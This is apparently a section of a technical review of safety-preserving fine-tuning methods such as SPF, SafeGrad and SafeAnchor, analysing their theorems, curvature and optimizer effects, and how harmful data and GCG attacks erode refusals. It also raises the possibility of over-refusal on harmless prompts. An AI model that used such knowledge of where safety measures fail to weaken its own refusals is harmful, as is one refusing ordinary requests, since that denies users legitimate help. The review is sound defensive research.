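Fine-tuning with SPF on mathematics and database queries made all three models safer than they were before, although SPF never adds a safety gradient. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to updates from the customer's data that happen to agree with the refusal gradient, because SPF applies those updates in full.

The effect could be large. In the earlier example, where the cosine jumps at random between 0.02 and −0.02, 1,000 ordinary steps move the weights only about 0.6 step-lengths towards or away from safety. With SPF, only the steps that help safety would count, so the weights would move about 10 step-lengths towards refusing. This would also explain why the models did not improve on harmful data, where few steps help safety.

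Harmless fine-tuning can sometimes strengthen refusals without any projection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. SaLoRA, another method that protects a safety subspace, raised it to 99%. SaLoRA did much worse when 5% of the data was harmful, with attack success rates of 84% on the Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94% to 96% for ordinary LoRA.

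SPF's gains are still surprisingly large. GCG, an attack that searches automatically for a string of text that defeats a model's refusals, succeeded 69.8% of the time against the original Mistral but only 10.4% after fine-tuning on database queries with SPF. It would be odd for training on database queries to do more for safety than the developer's own training had, so a likelier explanation is that the model became more inclined to refuse in general. Every step that SPF keeps because it agrees with the refusal makes that refusal more probable, and nothing in the algorithm limits this. The reported measures cover harmful prompts, the customer's task and general knowledge, but not harmless prompts that look harmful. A provider would need to test the model on those before treating the lower attack success rates as a benefit.

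### What SPF's theorems guarantee

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove two theorems about SPF under plain stochastic gradient descent. The first is about the customer's task. If SPF removes k directions from blocks with r rows, the guaranteed rate of convergence on the task gets worse by a factor of

r / (r − k)

With r = 4,096 and k = 10, the factor is 1.0024, so the customer would hardly notice.

This result assumes that the removed directions are random and unrelated to the customer's gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main finding that the safety and customer gradients are often negatively correlated. If what remains to be learned lies entirely in the removed directions, the task stops improving, however small k is. The experiments also suggest that the estimate is optimistic. At k = 100 the factor is only 1.025, yet mathematics accuracy fell noticeably. The formula is also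 meaningless for small LoRA adapters, where k can exceed r.

The second theorem limits the damage to safety. If the projected step is exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient, the safety loss doesn't change to first order, and only its curvature can raise it. Let C be the most that the safety gradient can change per unit of distance. Then each step raises the safety loss by at most

(C/2) × (length of the step)²

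This is why small steps help. Covering a total distance D in N equal steps raises the loss by at most C D²/(2N), so ten times as many steps over the same distance allow a tenth of the damage. Over a whole job, the theorem limits the rise to

C η × (fall in the task loss) + a term for gradient noise

If C were 1,000, the learning rate 0.00002 and the fall in task loss 1, the first part would be 0.02. This part doesn't grow with the length of the job, because the task loss can fall only by a limited amount.

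The noise term grows with the number of steps, and the proof seems to understate it. The proof accounts for noise in the customer's gradient when it estimates the fall in task loss, but not when it estimates the length of the steps. Correcting this adds C η² T σ²/2, where T is the number of steps and σ² is the noise variance. This is at least as large as the noise term in the theorem. So at a fixed learning rate, the theorem can't rule out damage that builds up steadily over a long job.

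C also has to be large enough for the sharpest point the weights reach, and fine-tuning can make the safety loss sharper. Guo and colleagues found that after a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, the curvature of the safety loss in one group of its last-layer weights rose to 11.2 times its earlier value.

### The argument from curvature

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026), Springer and colleagues make a broader case against projection. They argue that a customer's gradient can start out perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety and still turn towards those directions during training. They conclude that methods based on first-order constraints deal only with the start of this process.

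The argument has three conditions. Safety must depend on a few directions in which small movements do a lot of harm. The customer's first gradient must have almost no component in those directions. And the customer's loss must curve in a way that turns later gradients towards them. Springer and colleagues describe training as a continuous flow, where time t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. From a starting point θ₀,

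θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

where g is the customer's first gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the customer's loss. The first term stays clear of the sensitive directions and the second doesn't, so movement into them grows like t². The safety loss is at its minimum at the start, so it grows like the square of that movement, or t⁴. By this law, doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by sixteen.

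Take a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and let

L_task = −x − 2xy and L_safe = y²/2

At the start, the customer's gradient is (−1, 0), which has no component in y. But as x grows, the gradient also begins to push y up. The safety loss is about 0.00005 at time 0.1 and about 0.0008 at time 0.2, sixteen times as much.

The law is not as general as Springer and colleagues claim. Their proof applies only to early training and leaves an error term that shrinks like t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A change to the example shows that this can matter. If the safety loss is instead (y − x²)²/2, it has the same curvature at the starting point, but its lowest points lie along a curve. The customer's path then bends almost exactly along that curve, and the safety loss grows like t⁸, reaching only about 0.000001 at time 0.2. So the three conditions make damage possible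 but not inevitable. The proof also assumes that the starting model gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers on the safety data, and that training has no gradient noise and no adaptive optimizer.

The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the sensitive directions from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. This is partly a result of the method, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero directions out of the 4,096 they kept. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each final update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap mostly separated the harmful and subtly harmful datasets from the ordinary ones. With LoRA, it didn't clearly track harmfulness.

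They trained for one pass with all the weights and three with LoRA, so the results don't show how damage grows over time. They didn't measure how strongly the customer's loss turns the path, because that required too much computation. None of the runs used projection. The attack success rates of Zhang, Ma and colleagues can't test the law either, since they come from later in training and can't exceed 100%.

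### Does recomputing the safety gradient answer it?

The objection is serious for methods that choose a safety direction once, such as Safe LoRA and AsFT. The theorem doesn't apply to SafeGrad and SPF, which compute a new safety gradient at every step. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this by exempting projections that are "continuously updated to track the evolving sensitive subspace".

The first version of the two-weight example shows what updating does. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes the weights to (0.01, 0) and the second to (0.02, 0.0002). Because y is now above zero, the safety gradient is (0, 0.0002). This conflicts with the customer's gradient, so the trainer removes the y component of the customer's gradient. From then on, y stays at 0.0002 and the safety loss at 0.00000002, while x continues to grow. The curvature of the customer's loss still turns its gradient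 towards the sensitive direction, but the projection removes that part each time.

So recomputing the gradient answers the argument from curvature, provided that the trainer measures the safety gradient accurately and takes the projected step exactly. Those conditions are demanding, because the gradient that prevents the damage in the example is only 0.0002 long, and in a real model it would be easy to lose among other influences on the batch. Sun and colleagues similarly caution that OGPSA's steps are perpendicular to its reference directions only "up to refresh lag and stochastic gradient noise".

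### Damage from the optimizer

AdamW's rescaling can make a projected step increase the safety loss. In the earlier example, the safety gradient is (1, 1), and AdamW divides the two entries of the projected gradient (3, −3) by 3 and 1, giving (1, −3). A step with learning rate η then raises the safety loss by about 2η.

Adding the safety gradient, as SafeGrad does, may not be enough to prevent this. With λ = 1, the optimizer receives (4, −2) and turns it into (1.33, −2), which still raises the safety loss by 0.67η. In this example λ has to exceed 1.5 to prevent a rise.

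This damage can build up over a long job. With plain gradient descent, the steps shrink as the customer's gradient shrinks, so SPF's second theorem can tie the damage to the fall in the task loss. AdamW divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so its steps stay about the same length. If this rescaling consistently tilts the step against safety, the damage grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the tilt changes direction at random, much of the damage cancels out. SPF did well in its tests despite using AdamW, so on those tasks either the tilt was small or the helpful customer steps outweighed it.

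Researchers outside safety have found the same problem. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (Saha and Roy, 2023) reports that giving projected gradients to Adam makes a model forget earlier tasks, so it projects Adam's output instead. *PMOPD* (2026), a method for training one model from several teachers in turn, projects both the gradient and the finished update, because the optimizer Adafactor can also change the direction of a projected gradient. In the example, projecting the finished step turns (1, −3) into (2, −2), which again leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. A provider could do this with little extra computation, since it already has the safety gradient.

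### Noisy batches and narrow safety data

A trainer that estimates the safety gradient from ten examples removes a partly wrong direction. If the random part of the batch gradient is three times as long as the true safety gradient and unrelated to it or to the customer's gradient, the squared length of the batch gradient is ten times that of the true one. Subtracting the component of the customer's gradient along the batch gradient then removes only about a tenth of the real conflict from the step.

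The safety gradient that SafeGrad adds afterwards doesn't weaken in this way, because its noise averages out over many steps. With noisy batches, SafeGrad should therefore behave more like an ordinary weighted sum, and its λ should matter more than the projection. Larger safety batches would help, as would a buffer like the one Entesari and Fazlyab suggest for their limit.

SPF avoids this noise by using the same refusal at every step, but it can miss damage to refusals unlike that one, and this damage has more time to build up in a longer fine-tuning run.

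Training on a small safety set has a related weakness, because over many passes the model can memorize the provider's refusals, which brings the safety loss and its gradient close to zero. The customer's data can then weaken refusals to other prompts, with little safety gradient to counteract it. This may partly explain why mixing gets worse with more passes, although Zhang, Ma and colleagues didn't test it. Chen and colleagues check the safety loss after each customer step. This catches damage from the optimizer as well as from curvature, but only if the damage appears on the safety example that the trainer happens to draw. A provider running a long job could keep some safety prompts out of training and stop or repeat the job if the model's answers to them get worse.

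### Successive jobs

A customer may also fine-tune the same model several times, for example when new data arrives. *SafeAnchor* (2026) addresses the damage that accumulates over successive jobs. It removes the part of each LoRA gradient that lies in a safety subspace, and removes more of it in layers that matter more for safety. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), SafeAnchor also updates the subspace across jobs and returns to safety data when its monitoring detects a decline.

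Defences that measure safety against a starting model need to keep the same reference across fine-tuning jobs if their protection is to last. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance constraint lets the loss on every safety example rise by 0.1. If each job measured the rise from the end of the previous one, ten jobs could raise the loss on every example by 1.0 without breaking the limit. Measuring every job against the model the provider first released would prevent this. Using that model as the reference for SafeGrad's KL loss would prevent the same kind of build-up there.
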